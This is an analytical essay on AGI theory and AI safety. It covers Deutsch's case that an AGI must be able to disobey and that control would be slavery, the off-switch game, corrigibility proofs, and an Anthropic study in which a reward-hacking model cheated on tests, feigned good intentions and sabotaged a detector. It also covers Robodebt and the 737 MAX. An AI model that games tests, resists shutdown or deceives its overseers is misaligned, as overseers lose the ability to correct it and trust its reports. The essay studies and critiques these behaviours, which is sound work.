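In *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay in *Aeon*, the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argued that AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. In his view, the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades because researchers lacked a theory of how minds create explanations. He compared hoping that AGI would emerge from more powerful programs to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough.

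Deutsch gives calendars as one example. For years, every calendar he saw gave a year beginning with 19. When the years began with 20 instead, he was not surprised, because he had an explanation of how calendars work. From the same explanation, he expected the next year beginning with 19 to be 17,000 years away, though nobody had ever experienced such an interval.

The example refutes the idea that learners simply expect more of what they have seen. It is less effective against learning from data in general, because a program that had learned to count would also predict 2000 after 1999. But that doesn't explain how the program came to consider counting as a hypothesis. Deutsch argues that someone has to think of an idea before evidence can raise or lower its probability, and that theories of learning usually leave out this step.

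David Deutsch objects to reward and punishment because they make a program more likely to do what its trainer already wants, while a person who creates explanations can also conclude that the trainer is wrong. In a 2019 essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argued that an AGI must be able to disobey. A program that searches for the best chess move, however well it plays, cannot decide that it would rather not play chess and explain why.

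Later systems have blurred the contrast between reward and criticism. Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train AlphaProof to write mathematical proofs that another program could check. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though it took far longer than contestants were allowed. AlphaProof was learning from reward, but it was also making conjectures and discarding those that failed a severe test. Deutsch could reply that people chose the problems and the standard of proof. His distinction would then depend on whether a system can question its own standards, which is a much narrower claim than saying that learning from reward cannot produce new knowledge.

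### Whether it would be wrong to control an AGI

Deutsch concluded that a true AGI would be a person, so switching off its computer for good would be murder and forcing it to obey would be slavery. He also asked whether copies of a person's program running on several computers would share one vote or have one each. He thought that wanting to build an AGI incapable of harmful ideas was both a moral and an intellectual mistake, because a mind must be able to consider a bad idea in order to criticise it.

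Deutsch infers personhood from the ability to explain, and a right not to be controlled from personhood. Both steps are doubtful. A newborn can't explain anything, yet killing it would be murder, so we don't base the right to life on explanatory ability alone. We also consider whether someone can suffer or has interests of their own. Both might be true of an AGI, but Deutsch would need a further argument to show that they must be true of anything that can create explanations.

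The second step runs together several kinds of control. We don't let people practise surgery without a licence or keep nuclear weapons at home, and nobody calls this slavery. If an AGI were a person, rewriting its motives against its will or deleting it for convenience could be serious wrongs, but it would not follow that its developers had to give it access to a power station. Designing its motives before it exists is different again, because there is nobody yet whose wishes the designer could override. (That isn't a complete defence. Many people would object to designing a person who enjoys servitude.)

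Deutsch also thought that an AGI need not be especially dangerous. He believed that moral knowledge grows through criticism, as science does, and that a free society should raise AGIs as it raises its children. Safety researchers usually counter this view with an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, which was not written as a reply to Deutsch. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine could understand perfectly why people want to live and still have no reason to care.

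Deutsch can answer that indifference to human life is an error, and that a good critic will find its own errors. But the errors it finds will depend on the standard it applies. A machine whose final goal is to make as many bottles as possible will discover that some of its beliefs about glass are wrong, but it need not discover anything wrong with that goal. Deutsch's argument works only if every sufficiently good critic must eventually accept the same moral standards, and he hasn't shown this. Humans, the only examples we have, have criticised one another's moral ideas for thousands of years without reaching agreement.

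In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues argued that a system pursuing a goal will generally have a reason to prevent people from changing that goal, because the change would make the goal less likely to be achieved. The more competent the system, the harder it may be to correct a mistake in what its designers asked for.

Popper's politics support these researchers more than Deutsch's essay does. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper recommended judging political institutions by whether people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. He didn't think we could reliably choose good ones. Developers can't reliably tell in advance whether a new mind is trustworthy either. If they wrongly trust one and it acquires a great deal of power, the ability to remove it is a way of correcting the mistake. The same principle counts against giving a company permanent and unchecked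 control over its machines, whether or not those machines are persons.

### Learning the way children do

Deutsch did not say how to program the ability to explain. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and three colleagues suggested that machines should build causal models of the world as well as recognise patterns, and that they needed something like a young child's understanding of objects and of other people's goals. They also wanted machines to form new concepts by combining old ones and to use what they had already learned to learn new things faster.

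"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses the example of Frostbite, an Atari video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to collect material for an igloo. DeepMind had trained a neural network called DQN to play Atari games by trial and error. DQN practised each game for about 924 hours, compared with two hours for a professional game tester, but on Frostbite it scored less than a tenth of what he did. Later versions came much closer to his score but still needed far more practice.

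The comparison with the tester is slightly unfair to DQN, because he had already spent a lifetime learning about objects, animals and ice. Lake and his colleagues would agree, and they argued that machines need to get equivalent knowledge from somewhere. They also pointed out that a person who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by as little as possible. DQN's knowledge of the game was tied to one error signal, so it would have needed retraining for each new aim.

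Lake and colleagues' example of the alternative was their earlier program for handwritten characters, which represented each character as a sequence of pen strokes. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the program had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. It chose wrongly 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people. But the researchers had designed it around pen strokes and trained it on 30 other alphabets. The result is good evidence that the right prior knowledge can replace thousands of examples. It doesn't establish that people can supply such knowledge for less tidy tasks, and Schank's experience with FRUMP suggests that doing so could take a great deal of work.

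Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind raised this objection in a commentary published with the paper. They accepted most of the listed ingredients but wanted machines to acquire them for themselves, with as little hand-engineering as possible. Lake and colleagues had not insisted that the ingredients be innate, so the disagreement was mainly about method. This disagreement repeated the argument between Simon and Scott over programming knowledge directly, except that both sides now assumed the finished machine would learn.

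### The cost of a skill

Lake's character program learned from one example, but its designers had built a great deal of knowledge into it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a way to account for both training data and built-in knowledge. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by supplying enough of either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) endorses this point, noting that either can inflate a score in chess or Go.

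OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years and beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it. The program won more than 99% of these games, but within days one team had learned from a few defeats how to beat it repeatedly, and the program had no way to adapt.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. For one task and one course of training, his formula amounts to

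intelligence = value × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version averages this over all the courses of training that would bring the system up to the chosen level of skill, weighted by their probability, and then over all the tasks in the range. Its terms are as follows:

- Value combines the level of skill required with how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task.
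- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the information in the shortest adequate solution that is missing from the shortest solution to the training examples alone. It is zero if a program that merely fits the examples would also pass the test.
- Priors are the share of the solution's information that the system contains before training starts.
- Experience is the relevant information in the training data that is new to the system when it arrives, added up over the whole of training and measured on the same scale.

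Suppose two systems reach the same level of skill, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. Both start with a tenth of the solution built in, and for both the value is 1 and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 10 | 10,000 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| Priors plus experience | 1 | 10 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.05 |

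System B's experience can exceed 1 because information that it fails to retain counts as new when it appears again. A therefore scores ten times as much as B, not a thousand times as much, because the formula measures information rather than the number of examples, and most of B's examples gave it very little information. B would score even lower if its larger training set left less to generalise, since that would reduce the numerator.

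If A's designers had built in nine tenths of the solution and A had learned only the last tenth from its examples, priors plus experience would still equal 1, so with the same generalisation difficulty A's score would not change. The designers therefore cannot raise the score by moving knowledge out of the training data and into the program.

Chollet also separates the intelligent system from the skill program it produces. When a developer trains a language model and freezes it, the training procedure is the learner and the frozen model is its product. Scott similarly credited MYCIN's designer with the ability to acquire the knowledge in MYCIN. If the frozen model solves an unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples in its prompt, we can treat it as a learner too, but one with enormous priors.

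Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the formula depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general. Chollet therefore also published a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose interactive third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in 2026. The original has 1,000 puzzles. In each, a person or program sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on knowledge that nearly everyone has by early childhood, such as counting and the idea that objects persist. This makes comparing people and programs fairer, but the test doesn't directly measure how much training or built-in knowledge went into a program.

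Chollet's measure sets aside how much skill a system can reach when given more data, which may matter to a safety researcher. A developer with enough money can give system B its 10,000 examples. If the skill is breaking into computers, B is just as dangerous as A once both have acquired it, even though B's score is a tenth as high. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the general question as how the power of a cognitive system scales with more resources and further optimisation. It answers an earlier essay in which Chollet argued that AI could not improve itself explosively.

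How efficiently a system learns matters more for dangers that nobody has tested for. System B needs thousands of examples to learn to break into computers. Developers who want to prevent this can look for those examples and remove them, and they will probably notice if someone tries to put them back. System A needs only ten examples, and it might come across them in an afternoon of work after it has passed every test of what it can already do.

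## 2016 to 2025: what counts as an error, and which errors can be undone

### Machines with fixed objectives

A system that learns quickly from its errors will also learn the wrong thing quickly if its error signal is wrong. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces this danger to how his field defines intelligence. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine an objective, such as a cost to minimise or a reward to maximise, and call the machine intelligent to the extent that they can expect its actions to achieve that objective. Russell thinks this definition is reasonable for people, who have their own objectives, but a machine's objectives come from people, who are very unlikely to write them down completely and correctly outside a laboratory or a board game.

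Russell argues that a disaster requires only a very capable machine and people who can't say exactly what they want. The machine doesn't have to be conscious or invent goals of its own. Wiener made a similar point in 1960 with his example of a bottle factory. Russell also warns, as Soares and colleagues did, that a capable machine may act in advance to stop people from interfering with it.

Russell probably blames the definition too much. Developers give machines fixed objectives mainly because their methods work by optimising a number, and they would do so under any definition of AI. But researchers who define success as achieving a given objective will tend to work on achieving it and leave the choice of objective to someone else.

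Russell proposes to define AI instead as machines that pursue our objectives. Since those objectives are in us, the machine has to be uncertain about them and learn from evidence, including our choices, requests and corrections. The uncertainty matters only if evidence keeps arriving while the machine is in use. Otherwise, the machine could average over the possibilities and treat the average as a fixed objective. His new definition therefore makes learning essential, unlike the one in his textbook.

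### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such a machine would let a person switch it off. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot is designed to do whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know *U*.

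Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that *U* is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always decides correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is better by 4, because the person will stop the robot only if the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

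People sometimes press the wrong button. If this person decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, which is still more than 2. The robot should prefer to wait as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. (The paper uses a slightly different model, in which people are more likely to go wrong when little is at stake.) But a robot that was certain *U* is 10 would expect 9 from waiting for the same person and 10 from acting at once, so it would have a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes the right result, for example when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler should not be able to switch it off.

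*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) contains a related proof that if people's rationality is limited, a machine will avoid their supervision unless it is uncertain about what they want. This is a problem for a machine that keeps learning, because each correction tells it more about what people want, and as it becomes more certain, it has less reason to accept the next one. This does no harm if what the machine has become certain of is true.

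### A misprint in the reward

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the machine is certain of something false. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for Russell's framework.) One of his examples can be retold as a story about medicine. A robot can give a patient either a mild drug, worth 1 to everyone, or a strong drug, worth 2 to half of all patients and −50 to the other half, who are allergic. The doctor knows who is allergic and the robot does not, so a robot that works properly has a good reason to listen to her.

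In one robot out of ten, however, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates that the strong drug is worth 54 to an allergic patient. The robot is still uncertain about the allergy, as Russell recommends, but it will choose the strong drug whatever the doctor says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. A faulty robot meets an allergic patient 5% of the time, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Since no patient can gain more than 2, the doctor would do better without the robots.

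Giving her an off switch doesn't help, because a faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. If the programmers hard-wire the robots to obey the switch, she can order the mild drug every time and switch off any robot that reaches for the strong one. This is worth 0.9 on average. Even then, a faulty robot will avoid the switch if it can.

Carey also considered rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward was large, robots in working order switched themselves off too. A reward equal to what the robot expected to lose by stopping was enough if avoiding the switch carried a small penalty, but not if it brought a small benefit.

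Carey argues that an off switch is for when every other precaution has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the robot having the right model of human values. Russell could reply that the robot should also be uncertain whether its programmers made a mistake. But people would have to program that uncertainty correctly too, and Carey thinks that reasoning over every possible set of values is far beyond any real computer. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL machine will accept shutdown under four conditions, including that it knows everything the person has observed. The proof therefore doesn't cover the cases where a switch is most useful, when the person has noticed something the machine has missed.

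Carey's objection is convincing against relying on uncertainty alone, but it doesn't support returning to fixed objectives, since a robot with a fixed objective and the same misprint would also ignore the doctor. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes another approach. It proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all five criteria on a standard list for accepting correction in every environment of a certain type. It then proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with the safety rewards above the task reward, though someone still has to write those rewards without a misprint.

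### Passing the tests without doing the work

Reward hacking occurs when a learner finds a way to increase its reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The paper examines what else a language model learns when it learns to hack its reward.

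The researchers started with a model that had been through only the first stage of training, on ordinary text. They told it about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in documents added to its training or in its prompt. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to cheating. A grading program tested the model's code and rewarded the model if the tests passed. One way to cheat was to write code that stopped and reported success before any test had run.

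The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to behave worse in situations where cheating earned it nothing, though nobody had trained it to do so. In 50% of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be well-intentioned. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims. When working on the study's own code, it tried in 12% of attempts to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking.

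The researchers tried several remedies:

- Stopping the model from cheating also stopped the other misbehaviour.
- Ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to questions like those in a chat, made the model behave well in chats. It went on misbehaving when it worked on longer tasks by itself.
- Safety training on a more varied set of situations was effective.
- The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which they called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

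The researchers' explanation is that the model had already learned from human writing that cheating goes with other kinds of bad conduct, so rewarding it for cheating made the others more likely. When the prompt allowed cheating, doing it no longer suggested bad character.

Inoculation changed what the model learned from the reward and the cheating, but left both as they were. As with Dietterich's two squares, the error signal alone did not determine which general rule the learner adopted. This makes Russell's problem harder, because even if designers know exactly what they are rewarding, the model may pick up habits that they never rewarded, even by mistake.

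The figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the cheats and picked tasks where the cheats could work. The researchers were also testing their own company's methods. Inoculation solves only part of the problem, because the developer still ends up with code that doesn't work. The result for ordinary safety training is the most worrying, because a developer who tested the model only in chats would have thought the training had worked.

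### How learning theory counts errors

The researchers at Anthropic could retrain their model. After some errors, there is nothing left to retrain.

Regret measures how much worse a learner did in total than the best strategy it is compared with. After *T* rounds it is

regret = (the best strategy's total score) − (the learner's total score)

The usual aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If it grows as √*T*, the learner is 10 points behind after 100 rounds and 100 points behind after 10,000, so its average regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Researchers call such a method "no-regret", although its total regret keeps rising.

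A learner can meet this standard despite an enormous loss in one round if enough good rounds follow. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or not, that no single mistake does too much harm. Some proofs assume that the learner's actions have no effect on the problems it meets later. Others assume that it can return to any situation from any other, or that someone puts it back at the start after each attempt, which is possible in a video game but not when a robot operates on a patient.

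### Two doors

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to one choice, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to tell them apart. If the learner takes the first action with probability *p*, it chooses wrongly with probability *p* when the first action is the bad one, and 1 − *p* when the second is. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more, so no method can guarantee a better than even chance of choosing correctly.

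Now suppose that the right door is fatal, while the left door gives a modest reward and leads back to the start, so the learner chooses again every day. If it is certain to try both doors eventually, it will die. If it tries the right door less and less often, its chance of survival depends on how fast the rate falls.

| Chance of trying the right door on day *n* | Alive after 99 days | Alive after 999 days | Alive forever |
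| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/100 | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1/(*n* + 1) | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/(*n* + 1)² | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

In the second row, the learner has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying the door on day 999, yet it is still certain to die eventually. In the last row, it survives half the time because half the time it never opens the right-hand door. If that door had led to a fortune, the learner would have had the same 50% chance of never discovering it.

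### Curiosity and the cat

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a much more general version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as any agent could from their present position, in any environment a computer could simulate. This is a weak requirement, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it as long as it does as well as possible from there.

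The theorem needs one assumption, that no course of action in the agent's real environment leads permanently to almost perfect reward. Cohen and colleagues call this No Heaven. Under that assumption, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that after some time it never again has a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of destroying it.

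The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some risky course of action five times and then never again. A computer could simulate a world that looks exactly like the real one so far but gives perfect reward forever after the sixth attempt. The agent has to do well in that world too, and nothing it has seen rules that world out, so it must eventually try again. The same argument applies after six attempts, or six million, so the agent never stops trying.
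2. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *k* attempts is at most 0.99^*k*. That is about 0.00004 after a thousand attempts, and it approaches zero.

The No Heaven assumption is needed because an agent that already receives almost perfect reward has no reason to try anything else. In practice, the assumption matters less than it seems to. Researchers have designed several asymptotically optimal agents in theory, and Cohen and colleagues say their conclusion applies to all of them, with or without the assumption. One of these agents is Inq, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes as exploring more when it expects to learn more.

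An agent in the real world loses a great deal through incapacity, even if incapacity may sound better than destruction. For example, when psychiatric hospitals take away patients' pens to prevent self-harm, the patients also can't use them to write.

As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. People leave many questions like this unsettled, so they are not asymptotically optimal. AIXI isn't either, since it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

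The theorem is a good reason to stop treating asymptotic optimality as an ideal. It is a weak prediction about real machines, because no developer promises optimal behaviour in every world a computer could simulate, and because the theorem doesn't establish when the agent will be destroyed. It also refutes a natural reading of "learns from its errors", in which an agent counts an action as a mistake only after trying it repeatedly. Such an agent will not survive long in a dangerous environment.

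### Asking for help

A learner need not try an action if someone else already knows what it will do. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets a mentor choose the action and observes the result. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. But it has to weigh every computable environment, which no real machine can do.

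Plaut, Zhu and Russell wanted a method that didn't need this. In their model, each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the overall score is the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds. The agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore has to approach the mentor's, which is a stricter requirement than average regret approaching zero. The agent never sees the payoffs, because nobody can observe how likely a catastrophe was. It learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

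They make three main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy. The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it is worth little unless the mentor is nearly always safe.
- Advice carries over between similar situations. If *x* and *x′* are two situations, using the mentor's action for *x′* in *x* costs at most *L* × (the distance between them), for some constant *L*.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn by standard methods if catastrophe were impossible.

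The last assumption is necessary in some form. Plaut and colleagues prove that without it, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a rate that never falls to zero or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their example divides the possible situations into many small sections, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most of them.

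With all three assumptions, a fairly simple method works. The agent gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor, and usually acts on one of them. From time to time it asks the mentor at random, which keeps the number of mistakes down. It also asks whenever its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take, which keeps any single mistake from doing too much harm. As *T* grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero.

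How fast they do so depends on *n*, the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proven limit on regret shrinks as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), while the limit on questions grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). These are the results for a million rounds:

| Features | Limit on regret | Limit on the share of rounds with a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
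| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

The guarantee has little practical use with ten features, and describing a patient or a road takes far more than ten. The method may do better than its guarantee, but anyone who relied on the proof alone would need the mentor present most of the time.

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result from avoiding disaster to earning a high reward in environments where some actions can't be undone. They think theirs may be the first proof that an agent can do this while gradually ceasing to need help, in an unknown world with no limit on the number of situations and no second attempts.

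This supports Turing's view that a learning machine needs to be told things as well as punished. The agent learns about the most dangerous actions without making the errors itself, so defining AI as learning from one's own errors leaves out the only kind of learning that is safe here. However, the mentor must already know which door is fatal, so this method doesn't work for dangers that nobody knows about yet.

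### Trial and error for a whole species

Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that humanity can't rely on trial and error to manage existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. We usually deal with a new danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn, so we have to foresee the danger and act on an argument or a model before we have an example.

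One could reply that smaller failures usually come before a disaster, and that people can learn from them. The NZ Herald reports that Russell fears it may take a tragedy on the scale of Chernobyl before people take the problem of controlling AI seriously. This assumes that we could survive a disaster large enough to warn us.

The number of warnings we can expect before a fatal accident depends on the proportion of accidents that are survivable. If 99 out of 100 accidents of some kind are survivable and they happen independently, the chance of at least ten warnings before the first fatal one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If only half are survivable, the chance is about one in a thousand.

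Warnings also help only if people notice them and remove the cause. Plaut and colleagues accept that we can sometimes detect close calls, though not the exact probability of a disaster. The incidents during training in 2026 were warnings that developers did notice. In Anthropic's study, however, safety training removed the failures that appeared in chats and left the others, so a developer who relied on the number of visible failures would have relaxed too early.

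The reply therefore works for accidents that vary in size and share a cause, such as car crashes. It does not answer Bostrom when the small failures are hidden, or when a system's first serious failure also makes the system impossible to correct.

### Agents and optimisers

It would help to know which kinds of system are likely to fail in that way. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for agents, which they define as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. They worry about systems that pursue goals because these may also seek resources or resist being shut down.

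The main example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The mouse is an agent because it would start choosing left if the cheese were usually on the left instead and it had a chance to find out. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

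Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, instead classify a system by its internal workings. They call it an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective stored within it. The designer of a bottle cap was an optimiser because they searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle. The cap itself does no searching, so it isn't one. If training produces a neural network that itself searches in this way, the network is a learned optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

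Suppose developers train a program to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The program may learn to go to doors or to red things. Both earn full reward in training, so the developers see no error. If they then put it in a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, it may navigate efficiently to the furniture instead of a door.

The two definitions sort the five systems differently.

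| System | Agent? | Optimiser? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Benefits calculator | No | No |
| Retrained spam filter | Not unless the labels change | No |
| Frozen language model | Within a session, if it can find out | Unknown |
| Frozen model with notes file | Yes, if it records what it finds | Unknown |

Kenton and colleagues note that if someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room, so it does not count as an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same is true of the benefits calculator together with the officials who wrote its rules.

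The spam filter learns from error every night but may still not be an agent. If a fault swapped the two folders, messages the filter labeled "spam" would land in the inbox. Users would move the junk back to the spam folder, which would only confirm the filter's labels. Because the filter learns what people call spam, not what its labels cause, it would keep sending junk to the inbox until an engineer fixed the fault. A filter that learned from the number of complaints might change its labels.

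Kenton and colleagues say that the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't, since it can no longer adapt. This suits a program that plays one video game but is less convincing for a language model. They count people as agents partly because a person who is told that an action now has different effects will usually act differently. A frozen language model that is told the same thing in its prompt will often act differently too, though its parameters stay the same. Whether it counts as an agent therefore depends on whether "policy" means the parameters or what the model does after reading the message.

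A system with a store it can edit is easier to classify. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes one that works with business records. It changes a field, looks for changes it did not make, and writes a rule to explain them, for example that editing a quantity also changes the total. It can revise or drop the rule later, although its language model never changes. While it experiments, it fits Kenton and colleagues' definition well. Afterwards it answers questions from the finished rules without further experiments, so it would not detect a change in the effects of its actions.

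Hubinger and colleagues don't require an optimiser to learn after training. A frozen model could be one, and updating itself every night wouldn't necessarily make a model one. The spam filter is probably not an optimiser, because sorting a message into one of two classes doesn't usually involve a search, although the routine that retrains it is. Nobody can be sure about the language model. It can write out several plans and pick one, but this doesn't prove that it has an objective stored inside it, and researchers can't yet read a large model's parameters well enough to check.

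Each definition misses something a safety researcher would want to catch. A frozen maze program that heads for red things does not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' account of frozen policies, but it will still end up at the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues' definition includes the program only if it searches internally. They admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe goals that worry them, and a program with only well-trained habits might walk to the same furniture. Testers could discover the mistake by changing the colour of the doors, without looking inside the program, but they would first have to suspect that colour mattered.

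## 2015 to 2026: harm from programs that do not learn, and where laws draw the line

### Robodebt: a rule that averaged incomes

The benefits calculator never learns, but a very similar program did great harm in Australia. From 2015, the government used automated checks to find people it thought it had overpaid in welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

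Claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only annual figures. Pursuit's *Without stronger action, Robodebt could happen again* explains that the program estimated fortnightly incomes by averaging the annual figure. If the result suggested that Centrelink, the benefits agency, had overpaid someone, the program issued a debt notice without a human check. The notice did not explain the calculation, and the recipient had to prove that they owed nothing.

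Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| | Income per fortnight while claiming | Correct benefit | Benefit paid | Debt after 13 fortnights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
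| Using her real income | A$0 | A$500 | A$500 | A$0 |
| Using her average income | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$500 | A$5,850 |

Averaging is accurate for people whose income never changes, so it goes wrong mainly for people with casual or seasonal work. Senior officials knew before the scheme started that the method was inaccurate, according to Pursuit.

They also received many error signals afterwards. According to press reports collected under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 57*, a tribunal overturned 960 of the 2,699 Centrelink debt decisions that people appealed, and between one July and the following March officials reduced 7,456 debts to zero and 12,524 others in part. The program had no way to use this information. The government could have used it but kept relying on averaging until late 2019, when it admitted that the scheme was unlawful. In 2020 it agreed to refund 470,000 debts worth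 A$721 million, and a court later approved a settlement that newspapers valued at A$1.8 billion. Even if we count the whole department and its ministers as part of the system, it took more than four years to learn from its mistake.

### The 737 MAX: correcting an error that did not exist

Boeing mounted the engines of its 737 MAX airliner higher than on earlier models, which made the nose point too far up at full thrust. The Belfer Center's *Boeing 737 Max Crashes* describes the remedy, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the sensors indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS lowered it. MCAS used feedback control, with a rule Boeing's engineers had fixed in advance.

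In October 2018, one of the sensors on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading about 20° higher than the other. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the difference was about 59°. Each time, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down to correct an error that did not exist, much as a thermostat with a broken thermometer can overheat a house. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people. Ethiopian investigators found that a high reading from a single faulty sensor was enough to trigger MCAS, according to their report, which is quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3*.

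The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight but landed safely, which is the kind of warning people hope to get before a disaster. After the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin reminding pilots how to deal with false sensor data, but the second crash came four months later.

A program that learned might not have done better. If it had used the same sensor to measure its errors, it would have learned from false readings. Boeing's repair included another fixed rule, which compares the readings from the two sensors and stops MCAS from acting when they disagree.

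### The Dutch risk model and Microsoft's chatbot

The Dutch tax authorities, which paid childcare benefits, did use a program that had learned. It scored applications for the risk of fraud or error, and officials examined those with high scores. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* records that the program treated a second nationality as a risk factor.

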